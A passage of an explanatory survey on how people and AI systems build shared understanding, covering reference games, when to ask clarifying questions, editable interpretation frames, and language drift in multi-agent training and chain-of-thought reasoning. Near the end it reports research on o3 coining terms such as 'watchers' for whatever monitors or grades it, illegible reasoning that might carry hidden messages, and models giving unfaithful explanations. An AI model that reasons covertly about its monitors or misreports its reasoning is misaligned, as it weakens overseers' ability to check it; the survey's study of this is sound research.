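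Both parts of the rule are necessary. If only success counted, the speaker would learn from the fourth round to avoid "person", but it would learn no preference among the other three. If only length counted, it would prefer "person" to all of them. In line with this, the model rewarded only for success was accurate with human listeners, but its descriptions of photographs grew 7% longer during a game. A GPT-5-mini listener was close to guessing when given descriptions from the model rewarded only for brevity.

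The model trained on both then described pictures to people, who had to click on the picture it meant from a set of four. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and people's success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the last round, people also responded faster to its descriptions than to those of the comparison models.

Models without this training had shortened their descriptions far less. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5 hardly shortened its descriptions in their tangram game. The comparison is loose because choosing among four pictures is easier than choosing among the 20 in that game. The trained model's human listeners also could not speak, so it learned to respond to right and wrong guesses but not to questions or objections.

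The result helps separate learning the habit of forming agreements from reaching a particular agreement, both of which might need conversation. The model learned the habit in games with another model, with no new examples of people negotiating names over several rounds. (For tangrams, the researchers had first improved its vision with descriptions that people had written.) But it still reached each agreement during a game with the person concerned, whose guesses determined what the model could leave out.

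### Keeping a record of agreed names

Nobody can inspect such a model to see which names it treats as agreed. Bingham (2026), in *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data*, designed a listener that keeps an explicit record. In dynamic semantics, a sentence's meaning is the change it makes to what the listener takes for granted. Bingham's listener keeps its record in three sets: Γ for settled names, Ξ for pending names and Ω for rejected ones.

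When the director describes a tangram, the program works out which figures the description could fit. If it fits only one, the program adds the name to Γ and records in Ω that the name cannot refer to any other figure. If it fits several, the program puts those possibilities into Ξ. If it fits none, the program rejects the name and waits for the director to say more.

Suppose there are four figures, A to D. The director says "lady facing right, diamond head", which fits A and C, so both are pending. The director then adds "pointy feet", which fits only A, so the program chooses A. Two vague descriptions can also identify a figure together. If "pointy feet" had fitted A and B, only A would have fitted both descriptions.

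The program is weak at deciding which figure a description fits. It searches the web for pictures matching the words and compares them with the silhouettes. On recorded games with twelve figures, its first guess was right 42% of the time. But some searches had returned the target tangram itself, and when Bingham filtered out such pictures, accuracy fell to 29%. People get 77% to 80% right.

The program also cannot ask questions or remove a name it has settled on, so an early mistake stays in the record. DeVault and colleagues would find the same fault in it as in COREF, which did nothing when a user objected that there was no square. Bingham suggests replacing the fixed rule with probabilities so that later evidence could reverse a decision.

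Such a record could still be useful even if the assistant understood users better. If it listed "short: under one page" as settled, a user who meant one paragraph could see the mistake before it affected anything. But the user would have to read the list, which also takes time.

### When a question is worth the user's time

A clarifying question interrupts people and makes them type an answer, so an assistant should ask only if the answer is likely to save more effort than it costs. Let p be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, C the cost to the user of a wrong guess, and q the cost of reading and answering a question. If there is still a chance r of a mistake after the answer, guessing costs p · C on average and asking costs q + r · C. The assistant should ask when

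q < (p − r) · C.

Suppose a clarifying question takes the user 20 seconds, while reading a wrong draft, finding the problem and explaining it takes three minutes. If the answer always prevents a wrong draft, asking saves time on average when the chance of a wrong guess is above 20/180, or 11%. If a 5% chance of a mistake remains after the answer, the threshold rises to 16%.

As a middle course, the assistant can make its best guess and begin by stating what it assumed. Suppose the statement takes three seconds to read and lets the user catch a wrong guess in one minute instead of three. Assuming that a question always reveals what the user meant, the average time lost under each approach is as follows.

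| Chance that the guess is wrong | Guess without comment | State the assumption and go ahead | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 10% | 18 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 50% | 90 seconds | 33 seconds | 20 seconds |

With these invented figures, stating the assumption takes the least time on average when the chance of a mistake is between 2.5% and about 28%, which may be why asking few clarifying questions is not always a fault. But stating the assumption works only if the user can still undo the mistake. If the assistant is about to delete files that would take an hour to replace, a 20-second question saves time on average when the chance of error is above about 0.6%.

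Time may not be the only cost. Needless questions held back Mills and Healey's maze players, and they could make an assistant's users overexplain.

Researchers have trained programs to account for effort like this. *Learning Communication Policies for Different Follower Behaviors in a Collaborative Reference Game* (2024) trains a program to guide a partner to the right puzzle piece. The program's effort score is 0 for staying silent, 1.0 for a yes or no, 1.1 for a direction and 1.2 for describing a piece. It gains a point if the partner takes the right piece and loses one otherwise, so it does best by speaking only when its partner needs help. These scores measure the speaker's effort, but a chat assistant can produce a page of text with almost none, so its training would need to count the user's effort.

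The hardest quantity to estimate is p. Shaikh and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 to predict, from a user's message alone, whether the next one would be a correction, a clarification or a follow-up. Given one message that led to a particular outcome and one that did not, it ranked them correctly about 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. They then used its predictions to decide when to tell another copy of Llama to ask a question. This raised that copy's score on RIFTS to 54%, about twice that of the other models. RIFTS favoured this method, because the researchers had used a similar predictor to choose the test's questions.

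A model's own estimate of its uncertainty may also be a poor guide to when it should ask. In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle, similar-looking pieces led to many more errors but hardly any more stated uncertainty, so an assistant relying on those estimates would have asked about as often as it did when the pieces were easier to tell apart. The damage a mistake would do is often easier to judge, so an assistant could at least ask before taking any step that the user cannot reverse.

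## A poster for a five-year-old: repairing an abstract concept during work

Pointing to the right card can settle a disagreement about which tangram is "the skater", but not one about what counts as "visually appealing for a five-year-old". *Alignment Games*, by Hari Subramonyam, Maneesh Agrawala and Sean Follmer, uses a request in those words as its main example and describes how people and AI systems could repair such concepts while they work together.

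A person asks an AI system to revise a science-camp poster that has muted colours, formal lettering and a lot of text. The system produces a version with bright colours, rounded lettering and cartoons, but the person had imagined bold shapes and far fewer words. Both ideas fit the request. They also agree on which poster they are discussing and who it is for, so they already share much of the common ground they need.

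Many other words are as open to interpretation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance*, point out that a request for a "trustworthy" web page could call for the color blue, traditional lettering or more white space. People's ideas of a concept also shift over time. Subramonyam and colleagues cite research by the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou in which the features a person gave for a concept changed somewhat within two weeks. They argue that training cannot fully settle what words like "clear" or "professional" mean, because their meaning depends on the task.

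### What each side has in mind

Subramonyam and colleagues call the interpretation someone builds for a particular task a situated conceptual frame, and write it as

F = (A, V, v, R, C, O, W, CF).

A is the set of attributes that seem relevant, V the values each could take, and v the preferred values. R stands for relations between the parts, C for constraints, O for aims and W for the weight of each part. CF is the broader framing, meaning the kind of thing the person thinks the task is about.

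The table gives a possible frame for each side of the poster example. The relations, the constraint on the system's side and the system's aim are invented, and the rest follows the paper's discussion.

| Part of the frame | Requester | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Amount of text, shapes | Colour, lettering, imagery |
| Preferred values | Few words, bold shapes | Bright colours, rounded lettering, cartoons |
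| Relations | Larger lettering leaves room for fewer words | Cartoons go with brighter colours |
| Constraints | A child can understand it from across a room | All the original text stays |
| Aim | Make a child curious | Make the poster look fun |
| Weights | Readability matters more than novelty | Novelty matters more than readability |
| Framing | A children's museum poster | A birthday invitation |

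The frames differ in every row, but the differences can't all be repaired in the same way. The system's frame does not include the amount of text at all, so if the requester asks for something "less busy", the system may remove a few cartoons and keep every word. She first has to get it to treat the amount of text as relevant. The framing may also explain several other differences, since a birthday invitation suggests bright colours and a parent who will read the details.

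Some differences don't need repair. The requester may be happy with bright colours, although she didn't think of them. Subramonyam and colleagues ask only that the two frames match well enough for the task. A small disagreement about a safety requirement can matter more than a large one about what a word brings to mind.

### Correcting the poster or the interpretation

With an ordinary chatbot, the requester sees only the finished poster. If it looks "too childish", the cause could be the colours, lettering, imagery, amount of text or framing. When she asks for a less childish version, the chatbot may change the wrong element or spoil something she liked. Chat models seldom ask for clarification, so she usually has to work out the cause herself.

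An example with invented numbers shows why rejecting a poster may not help. Suppose the system marks each draft out of 10 for colour, imagery and simplicity, multiplies each mark by a weight and adds the results. Its weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, in that order, and the requester's are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7.

| Draft | Colour | Imagery | Simplicity | Requester's score | System's score | System's score after repair |
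|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons, all the text | 9 | 9 | 2 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| Photographs, all the text | 8 | 7 | 2 | 3.7 | 7.5 | 5.3 |
| Bold shapes, few words | 7 | 4 | 9 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 6.9 |

The system offers the cartoons. If the requester only rejects them, it offers the photographs, which she likes even less. If she instead gets it to count simplicity, and its weights become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, it chooses the bold shapes. Its weights still differ from hers but now lead to the same choice. They would also help with a leaflet for the same camp if the system kept them.

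Subramonyam and colleagues list 34 moves for making such repairs. Some add information about the situation, some change how the other side thinks about the task, and some edit the frame directly. They don't prescribe an order, but suggest looking for evidence before changing anything if the cause of the trouble is still unclear. Using moves from the paper, the repair could go like this:

1. The requester sees the cartoon version and says it isn't what she meant.
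2. The system shows her the frame it worked from, and she notices that it leaves out the amount of text.
3. She adds a fact about the situation, which is that children will see the poster from across a school hallway.
4. She asks the system to think of a children's museum instead of a birthday party.
5. She adds the amount of text to the frame, sets it to low, and ranks readability above novelty.
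6. The system makes a new poster. She checks that it has fewer words and that the colours she liked are still there.

If the system cannot show a frame, it could offer two drafts at the second step, one with all the text but no cartoons, and one with the cartoons but only half the text. Her choice would help show which problem bothers her more.

### What supports the framework

Nobody has yet tested Alignment Games with users. Subramonyam and colleagues developed it from research on human thinking and more than 200 hours of joint analysis, during which they compared their ideas with problems that users of existing AI tools reported. They illustrate it with three of those tools.

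In one example, teachers select passages from a textbook and an AI system writes quiz questions about them. Some questions were poor because the system had trouble identifying what to focus on. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that it judged importance by signs such as how often a name appeared, while teachers cared about causes and central ideas. In their proposed repair, the teacher removes name frequency from the system's frame, describes what a student should be able to do with the material, and gives causes more weight. The other examples concern what to keep when merging two computer-generated sketches and what counts as evidence in an essay. The examples show that the framework can describe a variety of problems. But the researchers acknowledge that the mismatches they infer may not have caused the original trouble, and that the repairs may not be the best ones.

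The closest user tests are of tools that show an interpretation users can edit. *ToMigo* (Hegemann, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which Subramonyam co-authored, describes one for graphic design. A language model reads a short description and some reference pictures, then lists the design decisions it infers, such as a cartoon style or a playful mood, with reasons linking them.

In the first study, people described design ideas and then rated how well the system's interpretations matched what they had in mind. The average rating across 280 ideas was 4.22 out of 5. But images made from those interpretations scored 3.98, no better than images made directly from the descriptions, which scored 4.02. Participants could not edit the interpretations, so this study did not test repair.

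The second study, which did let people edit, compared 31 people who used either ToMigo or an ordinary chat with GPT-4.1 for up to 15 minutes. ToMigo's users agreed more strongly that the system helped them work out how to get the best design (3.88 compared with 3.07). Answers to questions about giving precise instructions or developing their intentions did not reliably differ. In interviews, some ToMigo users said they had used the list to check, point by point, what the system had understood. Clark and Brennan say people look for this kind of evidence, but the study did not show that it led to designs closer to what people wanted.

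Park and colleagues likewise found that users of an interface with editable design concepts felt more in control of expressing what they wanted and interpreting the result. That feeling is worth having, but it doesn't measure whether two interpretations match.

The first ToMigo study also bears on whether such work needs a conversation. A requester who knows what she wants could ask for few words and bold shapes in her first message, but short requests leave things out. After writing their descriptions, the participants listed the features they wanted. Their descriptions stated 49% of these features and implied another 35%. The remaining 16% were at best weakly implied, and some contradicted the description. But people listed all these features before seeing a draft, so a form asking for them could have caught the missing ones without a conversation. Conversation seems harder to replace for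 preferences that people discover only when they see a draft.

### Whether the displayed frame is the real one

The system may report to the requester that it worked from colour, lettering and imagery when something else produced the cartoons. Subramonyam and colleagues accept this, and treat the displayed frame as a working description that both sides can inspect and change, without assuming that it reveals the model's internal state. They also warn that such a display may lead people to overestimate how much the system understands.

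Their position is reasonable if the frame controls what happens next. For example, *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that responds to a request for a picture of a homemade breakfast with an editable graph of what the user might want, including a 35% chance of a fork. The program uses the graph to write a more detailed request, so correcting the graph can change the picture, even though the graph does not describe what the image generator would have done with the original request. About 85% of the people in the study found such graphs helpful.

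The frame also has to be accurate if it is used to find out why an earlier poster went wrong. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report how heavily they weigh different attributes when making choices. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 fictional characters, each with random weights for five attributes, such as the ceiling height of a flat. The training examples never stated the weights. The models' reported weights had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights implied by their choices, so the reports accounted for less than 30% of the variation. After the models were trained on examples of accurate reports, the correlations rose to about 0.75, which accounts for roughly 55% of the variation.

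Newer models' explanations are also informative but unreliable. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Other models then predicted what each model would answer about a similar case, with and without its explanation. The measure of an explanation's value was

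(accuracy with it − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it).

If an explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, it removes a quarter of the errors and scores 0.25. Actual scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. But 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not intervening. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men.

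Even when a frame does control the output, the model may interpret some of its words in its own way. In *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language*, Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt (2025) looked for words that had similar effects on a model's writing although people expected them not to. Asking the small model Llama 3 8B to be "enthusiastic" made its text more dishonest in 97% of cases. Larger current models may not share this fault, but a requester who sees "playful" in a frame still can't be sure what the word will do. She can find out by changing it and comparing the posters. She can test the rest of the frame the same way. If she sets the amount of text to low and every word stays, the display isn't controlling the poster.

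### A puzzle that requires joint work

*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) provides some measured evidence on repair during shared work. In its task, a helper sees a target pattern of four pieces and types instructions to a worker, who has to recreate the pattern from 24 pieces, many of them similar. Forty people, half as helpers and half as workers, each solved a practice puzzle and four further puzzles with GPT-4.1. In half the games, the helper could see the worker's progress. The same pieces recurred in new arrangements, so a pair could benefit from agreeing on names for them.

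The researchers did not test any human pairs. They compared their results with what earlier studies of such pairs had led them to expect.

| | Expected from human pairs | People with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Success when the helper can see the work | Higher | Higher |
| Success over repeated puzzles | Improves | No reliable improvement |
| Amount of talk when the helper cannot see the work | Increases | No reliable increase |
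| Clarifications and repairs when the helper cannot see the work | Increase | Fewer when a person was the helper |
| Names for the pieces | Partners settle on short shared names | GPT-4.1 kept using long descriptions |

The most worrying difference is that the partners checked their understanding less when the need was greater. In one game without a shared view, a worker asked, "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and moved on to the next piece instead of asking the worker to describe the last one. Poelitz and colleagues suspect that people stopped asking because it didn't help.

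People did adopt some of GPT-4.1's terms. Each piece had an identification number in the code the model used to move it, and some helpers began writing instructions such as "put ID0 on 0,0". These numbers were short and exact, but people had to look them up or remember them, and GPT-4.1 kept adding its long descriptions.

Some of the differences may come from typing, since some of the earlier studies used speech. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models. The puzzle is easier to repair than the poster, because a helper who can see a wrong piece knows what to correct, while a requester looking at a disappointing poster may not know which part of the interpretation went wrong.

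Still, one exchange shows the difference between correcting an output and correcting an interpretation. A helper had GPT-4.1 place a cream piece with horizontal lines, then told it to rotate the piece 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the helper had to give the same correction again. Poelitz and colleagues describe this as the model forgetting a repair, but in the first puzzle the helper had only asked the model to turn the piece, and had never said that "horizontal" meant something different to each of them.

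## Models trained without a human listener: how their language drifts

During training, a model may use a word oddly thousands of times while nobody reads it. Its language can then move away from human usage, which researchers call language drift. By contrast, someone who asks GPT-4.1 to place a "horizontal" piece can at least see when the piece lies the wrong way.

A model's language can drift in several ways. Its wording can change while the meaning stays the same, as when it leaves out "the". A word can change its meaning, so that "punk" stands for any child. Or the model's concepts can change, so that it no longer sorts things into the categories people use. Readers notice strange wording at once, but they can miss a new meaning or concept because the sentence still looks ordinary.

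### A speaker and a listener that learn together

In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) had two models play a reference game with cartoon scenes. The speaker model described one of two pictures, and the listener model had to pick it out. Both gained a point for a correct choice and lost one for a wrong choice. Most of the speakers had first learned English from captions people had written for such pictures.

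One version of the listener, the joint listener, learned alongside the speaker and could adjust to its messages, while the other, the fixed listener, had already learned from human captions and no longer changed. After training, people took the listener's place and gave 400 answers for each speaker. The table shows how often each kind of listener chose correctly on the harder pairs of pictures, where guessing would give 50%.

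| How the speaker learned (with a joint listener) | Joint listener correct | People correct |
|---|---|---|
| From the game alone, with 100 meaningless symbols | 98% | 50% |
| From captions alone | 77% | 78% |
| From captions, then from the game | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a penalty for leaving its original English | 79% | 69% |
| From the game and captions at once, with little weight on captions | 94% | 71% |
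| By choosing among 20 captions, using a score for how well each suits the pair | 92% | 81% |
| By choosing among 20 captions, using a prediction of the listener's choice | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that invented its own code did best with its partner but was useless to people. Learning from the game also made the English captioner easier for its partner to understand but harder for people. The speakers that chose among captions avoided most of this damage because a captioning program with frozen weights wrote every caption, and the game taught them only which one to pick.

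Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar, as in "mike is jenny on the the tent". In semantic drift, the words no longer fit the picture. One speaker said "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground, apparently using "tree" to mean the ground. Pragmatic drift is a difference between how a person and the speaker's partner interpret the same message. They estimate it by subtracting people's success rate from the partner's, which gives 48 points for the invented code.

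Pragmatic drift can occur even when every message is fluent and true. In another test, the speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the picture. When training changed only how the speaker chose captions, people picked the right picture 92% of the time and the joint listener 88%. When training could also change the networks both models used to process pictures, the joint listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

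In one case, the speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess which picture was meant, but the joint listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the models had formed a conceptual pact, and that the sentence also conveyed something else, such as that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. The experiment did not establish which. A yellow hat would be a new meaning for the sentence but a concept that people share, whereas few people would think to look for a darker picture.

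These models exchanged messages constantly and found out each time whether they had succeeded. As they adapted to each other, their language drifted away from human language, which left people in much the same position as Schober and Clark's overhearers. Frequent interaction does not keep a model's language human if its partner is another model that changes along with it. The copies of GPT-5 that played tangrams together were not at risk of this drift because their weights stayed fixed.

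A fixed listener prevents such pacts because it responds only to usage it has already learned. When speakers trained with one, people's success rose from 69% to 75% for the speaker with the penalty and from 81% to 86% for the speaker that scored captions. It hardly changed for the speaker that predicted the listener's choice, and fell from 71% to 68% for the one that learned from the game and captions at once. A speaker can still learn to exploit a fixed listener's mistakes. The speaker that scored captions reached 93% with the fixed listener, compared with 86% with people.

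### Remedies from 2017 to 2020

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained models on 5,808 human negotiations over books, hats and balls, and then let one improve by bargaining with another. When training changed both models, their language drifted away from English. The researchers therefore kept one model fixed after it had learned to imitate the human negotiators. After every four updates that rewarded the other model for better deals, they gave it one update that trained it to imitate the human dialogues again.

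Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured the drift in a pair of translation models. One model translated French captions into English, and the second translated that English into German. The reward depended only on the German. The researchers scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shared with a human translation. Training raised the German score from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4.

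In one run, the first model began using "punk" for "child", a usage absent from its training data. It did so in 15 of the 35 captions whose human English version mentioned a child. In the paper's examples, the second model still wrote "Kind", the German for child. The meaning of "punk" had changed, but the models still used the category of children.

The remedy added two terms to the reward:

log P(German | English) + a · log P(English) + b · log P(picture | English).

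The middle term rewards English to which a separate language model gives a high probability. The last term rewards English that lets another program find the captioned picture. The numbers a and b set the weights of these two terms. With the middle term alone, a caption about an old man in a black jacket became a nearly fluent sentence that left out "black". Adding the picture term restored the word. With a language model trained on Wikipedia, the middle term raised the English score to 21.6, and both terms together raised it to 23.7. The best combination reached 26.2, close to the original score.

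The picture term is a form of symbol grounding because it ties words to what they describe. No person asks questions or repairs misunderstandings during training. These models kept most of their English without a human partner, but they still depended on English text and captions that people wrote.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, found a way to do without those extra rewards in the same translation game. Their method repeats a cycle:

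1. Copy the current English-writing model, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher on the game for a while, so that it translates better but starts to drift.
3. Have the teacher write English messages for many captions.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages for a limited number of steps, and let the German translator adjust to it.

Limiting the student's practice matters because a student with little practice learns regular patterns more easily than erratic ones. It picks up most of what made the teacher successful and loses much of the drift. Chains of human learners made an artificial language more regular in a similar way. Ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2, while Lu and colleagues' method raised the German score by 12.6 points without lowering the English score.

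They also tested what happens when the remedy stops. They ended the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training. Each time, the English score immediately began to fall sharply, while the German score kept improving. The match with English therefore needed maintenance for as long as training continued, but imitation between models provided it, and no person took part before or after the cycle ended.

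### Reasoning that only the model has to read

These models were all small by today's standards, and another model had to understand their messages. Current reasoning models write out their steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, no other reader has to understand those steps, but the model must still be able to use them because each word it writes depends on the earlier ones. The writer and the reader are then the same network and change together, much like the speaker and the listener trained jointly with it, so a private usage could develop in the same way.

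In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) checked how readable the reasoning of 14 models was. R1 and R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. The reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models was more readable. Among models trained the same way, larger ones tended to produce less readable reasoning, and harder questions also made the reasoning less readable.

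When Jose cut the reasoning off at the point where its readability fell below a threshold, accuracy fell by 53%. This suggests that the unreadable parts helped the models reach their answers. But the cut also left the models less reasoning to work from, so removing the same amount of readable text might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

Reasoning written in ordinary words can also be hard to follow if it skips steps. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weak models increasingly long portions of the reasoning of 12 other models and measured how often the weak models then reached the right answer. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to help slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12, but its reasoning was the second least useful to the weak models. Moonshot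 AI's Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in usefulness, so a capable model's reasoning can still be easy for a weaker model to follow.

### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, tried to establish when drift can happen. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable reward, the kind that rewards answers a program can check. They treat human language as a set of probabilities P, which says how likely people are to write reasoning z and answer y in response to a prompt x. A model π has its own probabilities for the same texts. Its drift is

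LD(π) = average over prompts x of Σ P(z, y | x) · ln [P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x)],

where the sum covers every possible combination of reasoning and answer. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if the model writes exactly what people would, equally often.

Here is an example with invented numbers, in which people have two equally common ways of explaining a step and practically never write nonsense.

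| | First explanation | Second explanation | Nonsense | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 50% | Almost never | 0 |
| Erratic model | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Repetitive model | 99.9% | 0.1% | Almost never | 2.76 |

Drift in this sense is different from unreadability. The repetitive model is always readable, yet it has drifted four times as far as the one that writes nonsense half the time. The formula averages over what people write, so the drift score is much higher when a model almost never uses a common human explanation.

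Sullivan and Koller prove three results. R(π) stands for a model's expected reward, which here is its chance of giving the correct answer.

1. **Reinforcement learning puts no limit on drift.** Over all possible training runs in which the reward never falls, the least upper bound of LD(π) is infinite. Such a run could end with a model that always writes the reasoning people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer.
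2. **Imitation does limit it.** If a model instead learns to reproduce a fixed set of worked examples, and its fit to them never gets worse, then LD(π) ≤ γ for some finite number γ.
3. **Any limit on drift also limits the reward.** For every limit ε ≥ 0, there is a looser limit δ > ε such that the highest R(π) among models with LD(π) ≤ δ is greater than the highest R(π) among models with LD(π) ≤ ε.

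### What the theorems do not show

The first theorem shows only that drift is possible. Sullivan and Koller count any series of models whose reward never falls as a training run, however strange the jumps between them. Real training instead makes small adjustments to a model that already writes human-like text. They cite other research suggesting that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model, which would work against drift. They agree that this kind of training does not cause drift by itself.

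The limit in the second theorem can be very large. It depends on the greatest mismatch between how likely people are to write a text and how likely the training examples are to contain it. If the examples are full of odd phrases, a model that imitates them well will use odd phrases too. This matters because developers may train a new model on an older model's reasoning.

The third theorem would hold even if the reasoning did not change, so it does not show that better reasoning must become less readable. Suppose people get a question right 60% of the time, whichever reasoning they write down. A model could write each piece of reasoning as often as people do and improve only its answers.

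| Model's accuracy | Drift |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.31 |
| 99% | 1.18 |
| 99.9% | 2.09 |
| 100% | Infinite |

The measured drift grows without limit because people sometimes give wrong answers and the model stops giving them. The same measure would put a pocket calculator infinitely far from people who sometimes make arithmetic mistakes.

Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can be entirely in the answers, but they argue this still affects language. On a problem too hard for people, human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers. If a model writes that same reasoning and then answers correctly, they say, it must interpret the words differently than people do. It might, but it might also ignore what it wrote. Or it might write, in plain English, a correct argument that people rarely think of. That argument would count as drift because it is rare, although anyone could read it.

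The practical evidence is also mixed. After R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, DeepSeek rewarded its successor, R1, for keeping to one language. DeepSeek found that such a reward made reasoning more readable but reduced performance, which fits the third theorem. In the translation game, however, the models that Lee and colleagues rewarded for good English and for matching the picture also produced better German, scoring about 28 compared with 24.5 without those rewards. Lu and colleagues' method improved the German slightly too. The theorem compares the best possible models under each limit, but training seldom finds the best one, and a limit can help it avoid poor solutions.

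### Thirty training runs on school mathematics

Sullivan and Koller hypothesize that a model's language drifts when the model has to discover a new way of solving a problem. They tested this on three small models that had not yet been trained as assistants. Each learned to solve school mathematics problems, five times by reinforcement learning and five times by imitating worked solutions.

To measure readability, they cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models then guessed the writer's answer from that part alone, without seeing the question. In a second test, the readers were copies of the same model from the other four runs with the same training method. In the table, a negative score means reasoning from reinforcement learning was harder to follow than reasoning from imitation.

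| Model | Correct before training | Correct after reinforcement learning | Correct after imitation | Readability to other models | Readability between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Before training, Qwen could already solve most of the problems, but it often wrote more questions after its answer. Much of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and only their reasoning became harder to follow. This was also true when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy.

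For Llama and Gemma, models from separate reinforcement learning runs also had more trouble following each other's reasoning than models from separate imitation runs. The researchers conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, so even a model trained from the same starting point on the same problems may be a poor judge of another's reasoning. The comparison somewhat favours imitation, because all the imitation runs copied the same solutions. But if reinforcement learning had led every run to the same new usage, the models should have followed one another more easily.

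The examples are mild. In one problem, a man takes a newly adopted dog to a groomer who charges $100, less a 30% discount. Llama wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100" and then correctly gave $70 as the cost of the grooming. Sullivan and Koller say it confused the two costs, but the wording may equally have been loose, since the arithmetic was right throughout. In another problem, it wrote "2 − 25 = 23" for two fewer than 25, which reverses the usual notation, but the intended calculation is still clear.

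These results support the hypothesis but do not settle it. The task was familiar to only one of the three models, Qwen, which also differs from the others in other ways. The reader models may also have seen many solutions in the style that the imitating models copied. A stronger test would train one model on both a familiar and an unfamiliar task. The experiments did not test the third theorem.

### New meaning or verbal habit?

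Larger models have produced much stranger text. Sullivan and Koller quote reasoning from GPT-5 that includes the lines "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". Researchers disagree about whether such phrases have meaning for the model or are habits that don't contribute to its reasoning.

The clearest evidence of new meanings comes from OpenAI's o3. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) examined versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They gave it tasks such as recording measurements that broke a limit. As training went on, o3 used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be monitoring or grading it from outside the task. Because these words look ordinary, the researchers had to read a great deal of o3's reasoning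 to notice this.

The model also used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing. Redwood Research is a real organisation in that field, so a reader could easily think the model was claiming to know who had set the test, and sometimes it may have been. The name seems to have broadened in meaning, as some brand names do.

In both cases, the word changed more clearly than the concept. People already know the idea of someone checking their work, so a reader who learns what "watchers" refers to can understand the sentence. None of these studies tested whether the model's concepts had changed too, which would require comparing how it sorts things before and after training, perhaps with Du and colleagues' odd-one-out task.

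Schoen and Nitishinskaya contrast these terms with "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes appear when a model's reasoning has broken down. Reinforcement learning can produce such words even when they serve no purpose. If a successful attempt happens to contain "illusions", training may make that word more likely, along with the steps that solved the problem. Jose considers such leftover words as one possible explanation for unreadable reasoning, alongside hidden messages and accidents of training.

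Some odd wording that looks like a new code is closer to human shorthand. While solving a puzzle about animals, DeepSeek's V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". This made the text longer for the model, because language models process text in pieces called tokens, and each full name is one token while each abbreviation is two. The model was therefore more likely imitating the way people abbreviate in their notes than inventing a code to save space.

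Both sides can therefore be right about different words. Researchers can trace a use for "watchers" across many tasks, while a run of repeated "disclaims" probably did nothing. Researchers could test an odd word by deleting it or replacing it with a plain equivalent, then checking whether the answer changes. They would also need to do the same to ordinary words nearby, since any edit might make the answer worse.

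### Why some models stay readable

One explanation for why some models stay readable is that they start out that way. A model that has first learned from clear reasoning may be able to solve new problems without changing how it writes, in which case reinforcement learning would change its writing little. Qwen's results on school mathematics fit this explanation, and so does Kimi K2 Thinking, though we can't tell from a single capable, readable model what made it readable.

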